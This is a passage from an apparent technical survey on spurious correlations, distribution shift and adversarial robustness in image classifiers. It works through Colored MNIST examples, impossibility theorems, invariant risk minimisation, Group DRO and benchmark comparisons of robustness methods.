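
Colored MNIST can illustrate all three claims if we add a rule that reverses colour to the two rules already compared.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 85% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% |
| Reverse colour | 15% | 90% |

The mildest claim is that no single predictor is the most accurate on both distributions. It holds here because following colour is most accurate in training, while reversing it is most accurate on the test data. A predictor that ignores colour is still attainable, but its iid accuracy is 10 points lower than that of one that follows colour.

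A stronger claim is that the input lacks the information that the desired accuracy requires. No predictor can have a higher accuracy on $Q$ than

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[\max_y Q(y\mid X)\big]$$

which is the average probability of the likeliest label. For the test images this ceiling is 90%. If users need 95%, the set $\mathcal{C}$ of acceptable predictors is empty, and no training method or amount of data will help.

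Recording more about each case can improve the best performance a model can reach, as the column on English proficiency probably did for the census model in Puerto Rico. Sometimes the limit comes from the labels instead. A rule that recognises every digit perfectly scores only 75% because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped some of the labels. If those flips were annotators' mistakes, the rule would already be as good as users could want, and the mistakes would lower only its score.

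The remaining claim is that the wanted predictor exists but the training data cannot identify it. Reversing the colour rule gives 90% on the test data, but nobody could learn to do that from the training images, which would be the same whether colour later reversed or went on matching the label 85% of the time. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a training method, describes ignoring colour and scoring 75% as the ideal result, but it is ideal only for someone who has no data from deployment. A few labelled test images would reveal the reversal, which is why some methods adapt a model after deployment.

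This last problem can arise whether or not the wanted behaviour lowers iid accuracy. Reversing colour would lower it by 70 points. In the stars-and-moons task, classifying by shape would not lower it, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

### How likely must the correlation be to persist?

Someone who can't see the deployment data can still choose sensibly between the rules. Let $\pi$ be the probability that colour keeps its training relation to the label, and suppose that otherwise it reverses as in the test data. The expected accuracy of following colour is

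$$0.85\,\pi+0.10\,(1-\pi)=0.10+0.75\,\pi$$

Following colour has an expected accuracy of $0.10+0.75\,\pi$, which exceeds the shape rule's 75% only if $\pi>0.65/0.75$, or about 87%. Reversing colour has an expected accuracy of $0.90-0.75\,\pi$, which exceeds 75% only if $\pi$ is below 20%. Between those values, the shape rule has the highest expected accuracy.

No other way of combining the two cues would do better. Averaging over the two possible futures gives a single distribution in which colour matches the label with probability $0.10+0.75\,\pi$, and the best rule for such a distribution is either to follow shape, to follow colour or to reverse colour.

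The threshold for $\pi$ depends on how bad the alternative is. If the association could weaken only until colour matched half the labels, following colour would be better on average whenever $\pi$ exceeded 71%.

Average accuracy may be the right measure for a company that runs a model at hundreds of sites, where good and bad outcomes can offset each other. A hospital that installs one model may care more about the worst case. Across the two futures, the lowest accuracy is 10% for following colour, 15% for reversing it and 75% for shape. No rule can guarantee more than 75%, because no rule could average more than that if both futures were equally likely.

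The safest rule also depends on which deployment conditions the developer considers possible. In the two training groups, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. A developer who expected deployment to stay within that range would choose colour, which would be right at least 80% of the time, over shape, which would be right 75% of the time. Shape is the safer choice only if the developer allows for larger changes than any in the training data.

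### Why some limit on the shift is necessary

Ahuja and colleagues consider the most demanding version of the worst case. They look for a predictor that minimises

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(f)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all settings in which people might use the predictor and $R^e$ is its error rate in setting $e$. If $\mathcal{E}$ has no restrictions, every method fails. Whatever two-class predictor a method returns, there is a setting whose labels are the opposite of its answers, and its error rate there is 100%. Any guarantee about deployment therefore rests on an assumption about what stays the same.

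Ahuja and colleagues prove that in linear classification, an unchanging relation between the stable features and the label is not enough to make the wanted behaviour attainable. In their model, a fixed line (or plane, with more features) divides the stable features into two classes, and a random fraction $q < 1/2$ of the labels is wrong. The input is an invertible linear mixture of stable and spurious features, whose distributions can change freely between settings. If the stable features stay within a bounded region in training and there is a gap between the classes, every deterministic learning algorithm has an error above $q$, the error of the true rule, in some setting. Adding more training settings of the same kind does not help.

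For example, let $u$ and $v$ be two stable features. In training, $u$ is always $-1$ or $1$ and $v$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the rules $\text{sign}(u)$ and $\text{sign}(u+0.5v)$ agree on every training example. In a deployment where $u=1$ and $v=-4$, the first rule gives $+1$ and the second gives $-1$. Either could be the true rule, so an algorithm that picks one of them could be wrong on every deployment example.

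The stable features here are fully informative, so the true rule loses no accuracy on iid test data, but the training data contain no examples from a region that occurs in deployment. This is less of a problem in regression, because a numerical target carries more information than a class. If the target were $u$, the formula $u+0.5v$ would give a wrong value for every training example in which $v$ was not zero. Arjovsky and colleagues could therefore prove that linear regression can succeed without this overlap between training and deployment, given enough sufficiently varied training settings.

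Ahuja and colleagues also show that classification becomes possible again when every combination of feature values in deployment also occurs in training and the stable features remain bounded and separated. Ordinary risk minimisation then succeeds, even if the resulting predictor uses spurious features. Their analysis assumes unlimited data. A finite sample may lack rare combinations, such as a poor picture of a cow on sand, and a trained model can still get them wrong. If only the spurious features leave their training range, ordinary risk minimisation fails, but under some further assumptions the wanted behaviour is still attainable with a training method that also favours predictors with low-entropy outputs.

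The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee of the wanted behaviour, but it doesn't mean that models usually fail. An algorithm may happen to choose the right line, or the inputs in deployment may fall outside the region where the candidate lines disagree.

### When ignoring the spurious feature is safest

Veitch and colleagues ask when the safest predictor ignores the spurious feature, as the shape rule does. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a variable $Z$, such as the genre of a film, if changing only $Z$ would not change the prediction. The deployments they consider have the same causal structure and the same share of each label as the training data. Only the non-causal link between $Z$ and the label changes, because a hidden common cause has a different distribution or people select the data differently.

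They prove that, under three conditions, the best invariant predictor on $P$ also has the lowest worst-case risk over all these deployments, for squared error or log loss. First, the association between $Z$ and the label must be "purely spurious", meaning that once $Z$ and the parts of the input it does not affect are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Second, there must be overlap, meaning that any value of $Z$ that occurs with one label can also occur with another. Third, either the label causes the input, or the input causes the label and the association comes from selection alone or from a common cause alone. In the common-cause case, the effects of that cause and the input on the label must be additive.

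The proof starts with a rival predictor that uses $Z$ and does better on $P$. With two labels, if the rival does better on a pair of $Z$ and label, it must do worse on the same value of $Z$ with the opposite label, because raising the predicted probability of one label lowers that of the other. Overlap ensures that these opposite pairs occur in the data, so a different selection rule could make them common, and the rival would do worse in the resulting deployment.

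The version of Colored MNIST made by selecting digits with noisy labels meets these conditions. The table compares the best predictor that ignores colour with the predictor that does best on the pooled training data by using both colour and digit shape.

| How often colour matches the label | Log loss, shape only | Log loss, shape and colour |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (as in training) | 0.81 bits | 0.51 bits |
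| 70% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 0.81 bits | 1.20 bits |
| 10% | 0.81 bits | 1.99 bits |

The predictor that uses colour has a higher loss than the one that doesn't once colour matches the label less than about 70% of the time, well before the association reverses. When they match 10% of the time, its loss is nearly 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that always gives each label a probability of one half.

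Veitch and colleagues also show that ignoring $Z$ is not always the safest choice. In one of their examples, a feature is present only if both the label and $Z$ equal 1, like a phrase that reviewers use only for good comedies. In every deployment, a film described with that phrase is good, so a predictor that uses the phrase always does better than one that doesn't. But an invariant predictor has to ignore it, because the phrase would disappear if the film belonged to another genre.

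The result also depends on how much the association between colour and label can change. The worst case covers every deployment with the same causal structure, including those in which the association disappears or reverses. If a developer has good reason to think that colour will match at least 75% of the labels, using colour would give a lower worst-case log loss.

### An attacker as the deployment setting

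The best-known dispute over whether a trade-off is unavoidable concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Standard accuracy is accuracy on unaltered examples, which here is the same as iid accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every alteration within a fixed limit. The usual limit is a maximum change of $\varepsilon$ to each input number, such as a pixel's brightness.

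Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task in which the two accuracies conflict. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but with 10,000 of them and $\eta=0.03$, a classifier that uses only their average is right 99.9% of the time.

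An attacker who can change each number by $2\eta=0.06$ can move every weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so the classifier that uses their average almost always fails. The strong feature survives, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into $-1$. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if any classifier has a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then

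$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=95\%$, the limit on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier reaches it by using only the strong feature.

The proof uses inputs on which the strong and weak features point to different labels. These make up 5% of ordinary examples, and the weak features give the correct label. Under attack they make up 95% of examples, and the strong feature gives the correct label. Since the classifier cannot tell an attacked input from an ordinary one, it must treat both the same way. Suppose it follows the strong feature on a share $s$ of the conflicting inputs and, where the features agree, predicts the opposite label on a share $t$ of inputs. Its standard error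 is $0.05s+0.95t$, and its robust accuracy under this attack is $0.95s+0.05t$, which is at most 19 times the standard error.

This is the same kind of conflict as in Colored MNIST. The strong feature corresponds to shape, and the attacker reverses everything else. The robust classifier exists and is easy to describe, but using it lowers iid accuracy by about 5 points, and more data would not change that. No classifier using these inputs can reach 99% on both iid and robust accuracy.

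A model can be robust to small alterations and still rely on spurious associations. For example, grass that fills half a photograph is hard to remove by changing each pixel slightly, so a model could resist attacks by relying on the grass more. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) finds that training on attacked data can increase or reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. In the paper's theory and simulations with two features, training on attacks that change each input value by the same amount reduced this reliance when the data were moderately biased. With very biased data, it did so only if the stable feature was the easier one to separate.

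### Are real images far enough apart?

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that their example explains why robust training lowers standard accuracy on real images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real classes are too far apart for this explanation to apply. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest training image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

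| Dataset | Usual attack limit $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance within training set, as a multiple of $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance from test to training set, as a multiple of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 36 | 45 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets.

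They then prove that if any two possible inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays so under any attack smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An attack smaller than $r$ leaves an input within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the answer cannot change. The theorem doesn't apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because normal distributions extend without limit.

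The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the check. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attack limit of 0.06. The conflict exists anyway, because the attacker only has to shift each weak feature by the difference between its averages for the two labels, which can be tiny even when individual examples lie far apart.

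Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, not the distributions behind them. Their data show that some function is both accurate and robust on these test sets. To conclude that a classifier could do as well on new images, one must assume that the separation between classes holds for those too.

Human vision is separate evidence that classification can be both accurate and robust, but people also misclassify some attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had misclassified. Their accuracy was 25% lower on these than on the unaltered versions. Assuming people would correctly classify the other 7,371 attacked images, as the network did, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be about 90%. The study judged 727 of the attacked images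 invalid. An attack can apparently make an image invalid without bringing it close to any real image of another class, so 100% robust accuracy may require labels that no longer fit the images.

### The cost in trained networks

In practice, robust training has so far usually reduced standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers, published up to 2024 and taken from a public leaderboard, with ordinarily trained models. For 90 of them, a published result was available for an ordinarily trained model of exactly the same design. Among these 90, the average drop in standard accuracy ranged from 4.0 points, on CIFAR-10 with the weakest type of attack, to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. The results for ordinarily trained models came from other projects, so differences in training recipes or data may account for part of the gap.

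Experiments by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues suggest that some of this loss comes from poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10 test images, an ordinary network scored 93.8% without an attack and 0% under attack, while one of their robust networks scored 84.5% without an attack and 48.6% under attack. The robust network classified about 91% of attacked training images correctly, so it had learned to resist attacks mainly on the images it was trained on. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised a robust network's accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% on ordinary images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Since dropout removed part of the loss, a conflict in the data cannot have made that part unavoidable.

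### A robust classifier that no one can learn

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that a robust classifier can exist without any loss of iid accuracy and still be impossible for any learning algorithm to find. Each input in their task has $d-1$ large features, which are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and one tiny feature. An unknown function $\phi$ assigns a label to each combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label.

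A classifier that uses the tiny feature is 100% accurate, but an attacker can erase that feature by setting it to zero. Applying $\phi$ to the large features gives 100% accuracy with or without the attack. But an algorithm has to see nearly every combination of the large features' values to learn $\phi$, because knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the label of another.

For $n$ training examples, $d$ is set to $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$. With 1,000 examples, $d$ is 17 and there are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ combinations of large features. The training set covers at most 1.5% of them. Under attack, any algorithm can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average.

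More data would eventually solve this problem, unlike the conflict in Colored MNIST. Prach and Lampert prove that if a classifier takes $d$ input numbers between 0 and 1 and resists changes of up to $\delta$ in each, then $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to $\delta/2$. With only ten input numbers and $\delta=0.1$, this bound is already 370 billion examples.

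The lower bound is an average over all possible functions $\phi$, most of which have no pattern. Real labels are more regular, and an algorithm biased towards regular functions can learn from far fewer examples. But a milder version of the problem seems to occur in real images. Prach and Lampert found that robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose reliably with the amount of training data. They also found directions in these datasets that, much like the tiny feature, contain very little of the variation between images but are enough for accurate ordinary classification.

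### Limits that belong to the model class

Sometimes the model class is too narrow to include the wanted predictor. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran the view that a robust classifier has to be more complex than an ordinary one, so making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy when the model class does not allow enough complexity.

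In a small case of Prach and Lampert's task, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the label is their product, and $x_3$ is 0.01 times the label. A linear classifier that uses $x_3$ is always right until an attacker sets $x_3$ to zero. Without $x_3$, no linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ right. Within the linear class, robustness therefore lowers iid accuracy by 25 points. If the class also includes the rule that multiplies the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$, robustness causes no loss of accuracy on the same data.

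A measured trade-off may not hold for methods that use more knowledge of the task. On Camelyon17, such methods avoided the trade-off that Teney and colleagues had measured. One of them, which Veitch and colleagues also describe, uses a model of how images vary to generate altered images for training. The altered images provide information that the labels from the original hospitals could not, about which differences between images do not matter.

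## What reduces each kind of failure, and what does it cost?

A remedy for a structural failure may do nothing for underspecification, and the reverse, so it helps to know the cause before choosing.

### Changing the data or the input

The simplest remedy is to delete the misleading cue, for example by cropping out ink marks. This can lower iid accuracy even when the cue adds no information to the stable features. Khani and Liang (2021), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear regression with more weights than training examples.

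A small example shows how removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy. Suppose the target is $x_1+x_2$ and a spurious feature $s$ equals the target. The only training example has $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and $s=1$. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit it, which are one half each on $x_1$ and $s$. For a new example with $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ and $s=1$, the correct answer is 1 and the model predicts 0.5. Without $s$, all the weight goes to $x_1$ and the model predicts 0. The training example contained no information about $x_2$, and $s$ partly made up for that. With a second, different training example, removing $s$ would no longer reduce accuracy.

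Another option is to collect more pictures of animals on unusual ground. Among 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, 900 show an animal on its usual ground and 100 do not. Adding 800 more of the unusual pictures would make the two groups equal, so the background would no longer help identify the animal. A predictor trained on the larger set would have to guess the species when an animal faces away, and would score 90% on the original $P$ instead of 98%. The new pictures make the training data more like the data in deployment, but the behaviour needed there still conflicts with accuracy on the old test.

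Recording missing information can remove the conflict. If the pneumonia records had included treatment, a model would not have had to use asthma as a proxy for intensive care. The hospital would still have needed records of some asthmatics who stayed at home, because without them no model could learn the risk for such patients.

### Reweighting groups

Reweighting gets a similar effect from data that developers already have. To balance the cow pictures, each picture of an animal on unusual ground needs a weight of 5 and every other picture a weight of 0.56. Besides lowering iid accuracy by 8 points, reweighting makes training noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 10,000 pictures with these weights are equivalent to about 3,600 unweighted ones.

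Weighting training examples may also have little effect on a model that fits all of them. Like the repeated images in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment, example weights don't change which classifier has the largest margin. Developers therefore usually have to stop training early or penalise large model parameters as well.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

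$$\min_f \max_{G} R_G(f)$$

The result depends on who defines the groups and how. With the two training groups of Colored MNIST, the method favours colour over shape because colour has the higher worst-group accuracy, 80% against 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, a solution to this kind of problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the groups' losses. Colour stays reliable under any weighting of these two groups. If each combination of label and colour is its own group instead, a model that follows colour has 0% accuracy in two of the four groups, so the method favours shape.

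Leaving a group out of Group DRO can make a model do worse on that group than ordinary training would. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that every population with several groups contains at least one that is risky to omit. When that group is omitted, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some Group DRO solution does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. They don't claim that every omission does harm.

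### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It needs training data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, between which the spurious association varies. Let $\Phi$ turn the input into features and let $w$ turn those features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues choose both to minimise the total risk over the environments $e$,

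$$\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)$$

under one constraint: the same $w$ must be the best possible in every environment, so that no other way of using the features $\Phi$ would give a lower risk in any of them. In Colored MNIST, shape meets this constraint but colour does not, because the best prediction from shape is 75% certain in both environments, while the best prediction from colour is 80% certain in one and 90% certain in the other.

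Solving this exactly is difficult. The practical version multiplies the predictor's output by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and adds a penalty wherever a change in $w$ would lower the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

For the best predictor that uses both shape and colour, the gradient of the log loss is about −0.058 where colour matches 90% of the labels, because the predictor is underconfident there. Where colour matches 80%, the predictor is overconfident and the gradient is 0.058. For the best shape-only predictor, both gradients are zero. This predictor has a higher loss, but a lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 60.

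In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9% and lowered accuracy on the training groups from 87.4% to 70.8%. Ignoring colour accounts for 10 points of that drop. Memorised images and IRM's failure to reach the 75% ceiling probably explain much of the rest.

### Why IRM fails when the stable features are fully informative

If shape determines every label, a predictor can give colour some weight and still make no errors. This predictor and one that ignores colour are then both optimal in every environment, so both satisfy IRM's constraint. Ahuja and colleagues show that even infinitely many such environments would not distinguish between them. IRM excludes predictors whose best use of a feature varies between environments, but here the variation in colour never affects a decision.

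Their remedy adds an information bottleneck, which favours predictors that keep as little information about the input as possible. If shape is a coin flip and colour agrees with it 90% of the time, shape alone takes 1 bit to record and the two together take 1.47 bits. Both options make no errors, so the cheaper one wins. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output:

$$\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big)$$

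The bottleneck can also favour a spurious feature over stable ones. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two stable features differ, and a spurious feature matches the label more reliably than that rule does. The bottleneck favours the spurious feature because it carries only 1 bit, while the stable pair carries 2, so a developer would need the IRM penalty to exclude it.

On a synthetic version of the cow and camel task with three environments, ordinary training had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%. Adding the bottleneck to either reduced the error to zero. But with six environments, ordinary training with the bottleneck had an error rate of 2%, while IRM with the bottleneck had 43%. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining IRM and the bottleneck when developers don't know whether their stable features are fully informative. In theory the combination works in both cases,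 but these results suggest it may need careful tuning.

### Finding a suitable model among equals

The easiest way to reduce underspecification is to train several models and keep one that passes a stress test. If one run in ten passes, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. This requires extra training and a new stress test to confirm the result. It fails when every run learns the same shortcut.

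Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, force the models apart instead. They train several at once and penalise each pair for responding to the same changes in the input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}=\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\,\nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

Used alone, this penalty produced models that depended on a few isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images.

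The method was tested on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Models trained in the ordinary way used only the easiest picture, a handwritten digit, and did no better than chance when one of the others determined the label. With eight diverse models and some fine-tuning, the best model for each picture averaged 84.8% accuracy, close to the 85.5% averaged by models trained directly on the test conditions. On Camelyon17, the best of twelve models reached 82.5% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training.

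Both results depend on using labels from the test conditions to choose the best model. For Camelyon17, fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospital would have given almost the same ranking of models, which seems a modest amount of labelling. But the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another.

Nothing in the collages indicates which picture matters, so developers have to supply that knowledge through the design of the model or by altering training images in ways that should not affect the answer. For example, random colour changes make a bird classifier less likely to rely on tint. The same changes would harm a traffic-sign classifier, because the colour of a sign carries meaning.

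### Why averaging cannot remove a shared error

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Suppose that model $i$ predicts $y+b+e_i$, where $b$ is an error common to all the models and $e_i$ varies independently between them, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ models has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

With $b=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, one model has an error of 2 and an ensemble of ten has an error of 1.1, but adding more models never brings it below 1. Different pretraining seeds helped the reward-model ensembles because they made the models' errors less alike.

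Voting among models reduces errors when most runs avoid the shortcut, but it can make them more frequent when most runs use it. If five models each have an independent 30% chance of being wrong about a picture, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. On the collages, simple ensembles failed completely.

Averaging predictors cannot solve a structural failure either. With a convex loss, such as squared error, the average of near-optimal predictors is also near-optimal. If the model class contains that average, it also lacks the required behaviour, as does every near-optimal predictor in the class.

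### Relearning the unstable feature after deployment

Ignoring colour in Colored MNIST gives 75% on the test data, though a predictor that knew about the reversal could reach 90%. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to recover the difference using unlabelled data from deployment:

1. On the training environments, learn a stable predictor, for example with IRM, and extract the unstable features separately. Calibrate the stable predictor, so that it is right 75% of the time when it reports 75% confidence.
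2. Run it on unlabelled deployment data and treat its probabilities as provisional labels.
3. Estimate from those probabilities how often the provisional labels are right. Call the rates $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ for examples whose true label is 0 and 1.
4. Train a new classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
5. Correct its output for the errors in the provisional labels.
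6. Combine it with the stable predictor.

If $\hat Y$ is the provisional label and $u$ the value of the unstable feature, the correction in step 5 is

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid u)=\frac{\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid u)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

Step 6 adds the log-odds from the two predictors and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, so that the frequency does not count twice.

For the coloured digits, the provisional labels are right with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$. Of the test digits whose colour indicated label 1 in training, only 10% have that label, and the provisional labels for the whole group average 0.40. The correction needs no true test labels and gives $(0.40+0.625-1)/0.25=0.10$, which shows that the relationship between colour and label has reversed. Without the correction, colour would look like a weak cue and shape would always override it.

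On synthetic data with these test proportions, Eastwood and colleagues measured accuracies of 9.9% for ordinary training, 74.9% for IRM and 89.2% for their method. The gains were smaller on real images. On sketches in PACS, accuracy rose from 65.4% with ordinary training to 69.7% with their stable predictor and 71.8% after adaptation. On Camelyon17, all the methods did about equally well after proper tuning.

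The method needs a stable predictor that is well calibrated and better than chance in deployment. It also assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. The coloured-digits version with a hidden common cause breaks this assumption, because colour there depends on whether someone flipped the label. Colour alone would then not help the new classifier predict the provisional labels, and the method would stay at 75% accuracy even though 90% is possible. The assumption may be stronger than necessary, since the method reached 88.6% on another synthetic dataset that violates it. A more serious risk is that the "stable" predictor still uses some colour, because the new classifier would then learn the old association from the provisional labels.

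Adaptation avoids the usual loss of iid accuracy, because the predictor can use colour wherever colour is reliable. On data from $P$ it would relearn that colour matches 85% of the labels. But developers must wait for deployment data, and users get a model that nobody tested before release.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. They tried the same number of random settings for every method and repeated the whole search three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method consistently beat ordinary risk minimisation. Their version of it exceeded the best published results; for example, it scored 85.7% on PACS, against 84.5%. That comparison is uneven because they used a larger network than most earlier work.

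Results on medical data were similar. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, trained networks on American chest X-rays and tested them at a hospital abroad. Across eight diagnoses, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.862, and none of seven domain generalization methods did better when the researchers chose settings using data from the training hospitals. For pneumonia alone, the best of these methods reached 0.756, compared with 0.718 for ordinary training and 0.841 for a network trained at the foreign hospital itself. When the researchers added strong artificial cues to intensive-care records, some methods helped, but they still performed far worse than a model trained without the cue.

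Benchmarks also disagree about which remedy is best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To see why, they compared an ordinary model with a reweighted one on each benchmark's worst group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{ordinary model})}$$

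$K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the predictions worse. The spurious association is probably not the main difficulty in NICO++, so a method designed to remove it would help little. Simple reweighting, resampling and Group DRO were among the few methods that did consistently well. Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate $K$ for their own data and look for a benchmark with a similar value. This led to a better choice of method for five of eight datasets, though the gain over the usual practice was only 0.6 points on photographs of household objects.

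### Recent results, with the cost included

Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, starts from an ordinary model and a held-out fifth of the training data. It gives more weight to examples whose correct label the model assigned a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the model's internal features along which those examples vary most, and adjusts the output only along these directions. It doesn't need group labels. The table compares average and worst-group accuracy when nobody knew the relevant groups during training or tuning.

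| Dataset | Ordinary, average | MARLA, average | Ordinary, worst group | MARLA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1% | 93.7% | 69.1% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 95.0% | 95.2% | 57.6% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 85.4% | 91.4% | 63.2% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 81.0% | 81.2% | 66.4% | 69.7% |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) | 80.0% | 81.0% | 72.1% | 78.2% |
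| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 88.6% | 79.6% | 41.7% | 75.3% |

On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose by 25 points with no loss in average accuracy. The original failure to reach 80% accuracy in every group was therefore not structural.

The Waterbirds average is not iid accuracy, because the test set shows birds equally often on both backgrounds, unlike the training data. For CivilComments, the same paper also reports an ordinary model with an average accuracy of 92.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 48.0%. Compared with that model, MARLA lowers average accuracy by about one point instead of raising it by six.

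On CheXpert, average accuracy fell by 9 points while worst-group accuracy rose by 34. Every other method that brought worst-group accuracy above 70% had an average of at most 81%, so a real conflict between the two is plausible. However, the conflict may have little to do with a spurious cue. Retraining the last layer on balanced classes, without trying to find difficult groups, gave 79.3% on average and 74.6% in the worst group. When a diagnosis is rare and an image is unclear, "healthy" is usually the answer most likely to be correct, and a model that detects more sick patients will raise more false alarms.

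Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report larger gains. They trained on three of each benchmark's four groups and adapted to unlabelled images from the fourth. Accuracy on that group rose from 48.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds and from 35.5% to 85.0% on CelebA, but only from 0.9% to 7.5% on Colored MNIST. They tuned the method on a few labelled images from the fourth group. Without those images, accuracy was 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA.

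These figures cover only the fourth group, so they don't measure any loss of iid accuracy. Each group in these benchmarks normally combines one label with one value of the cue, so a model could score 100% on the fourth group by giving every picture that group's label. Some of the gain may come from predicting that label more often.

### Choosing a model by iid accuracy

Most developers try many settings and keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from $P$. In a structural conflict, this discards the models they need. In Colored MNIST, models that follow colour have the highest iid accuracy, so a search over the IRM penalty $\lambda$ would favour values near zero, which make IRM almost the same as ordinary training.

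A common alternative is to hold out a whole environment. The developer trains on the others, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each environment, and averages the results. This works only if the association varies enough between environments.

| Data used to choose | Follow colour | Follow shape | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from both training groups | 85% | 75% | Colour |
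| Each training group left out in turn | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| A group in which colour matches half the labels | 50% | 75% | Shape |
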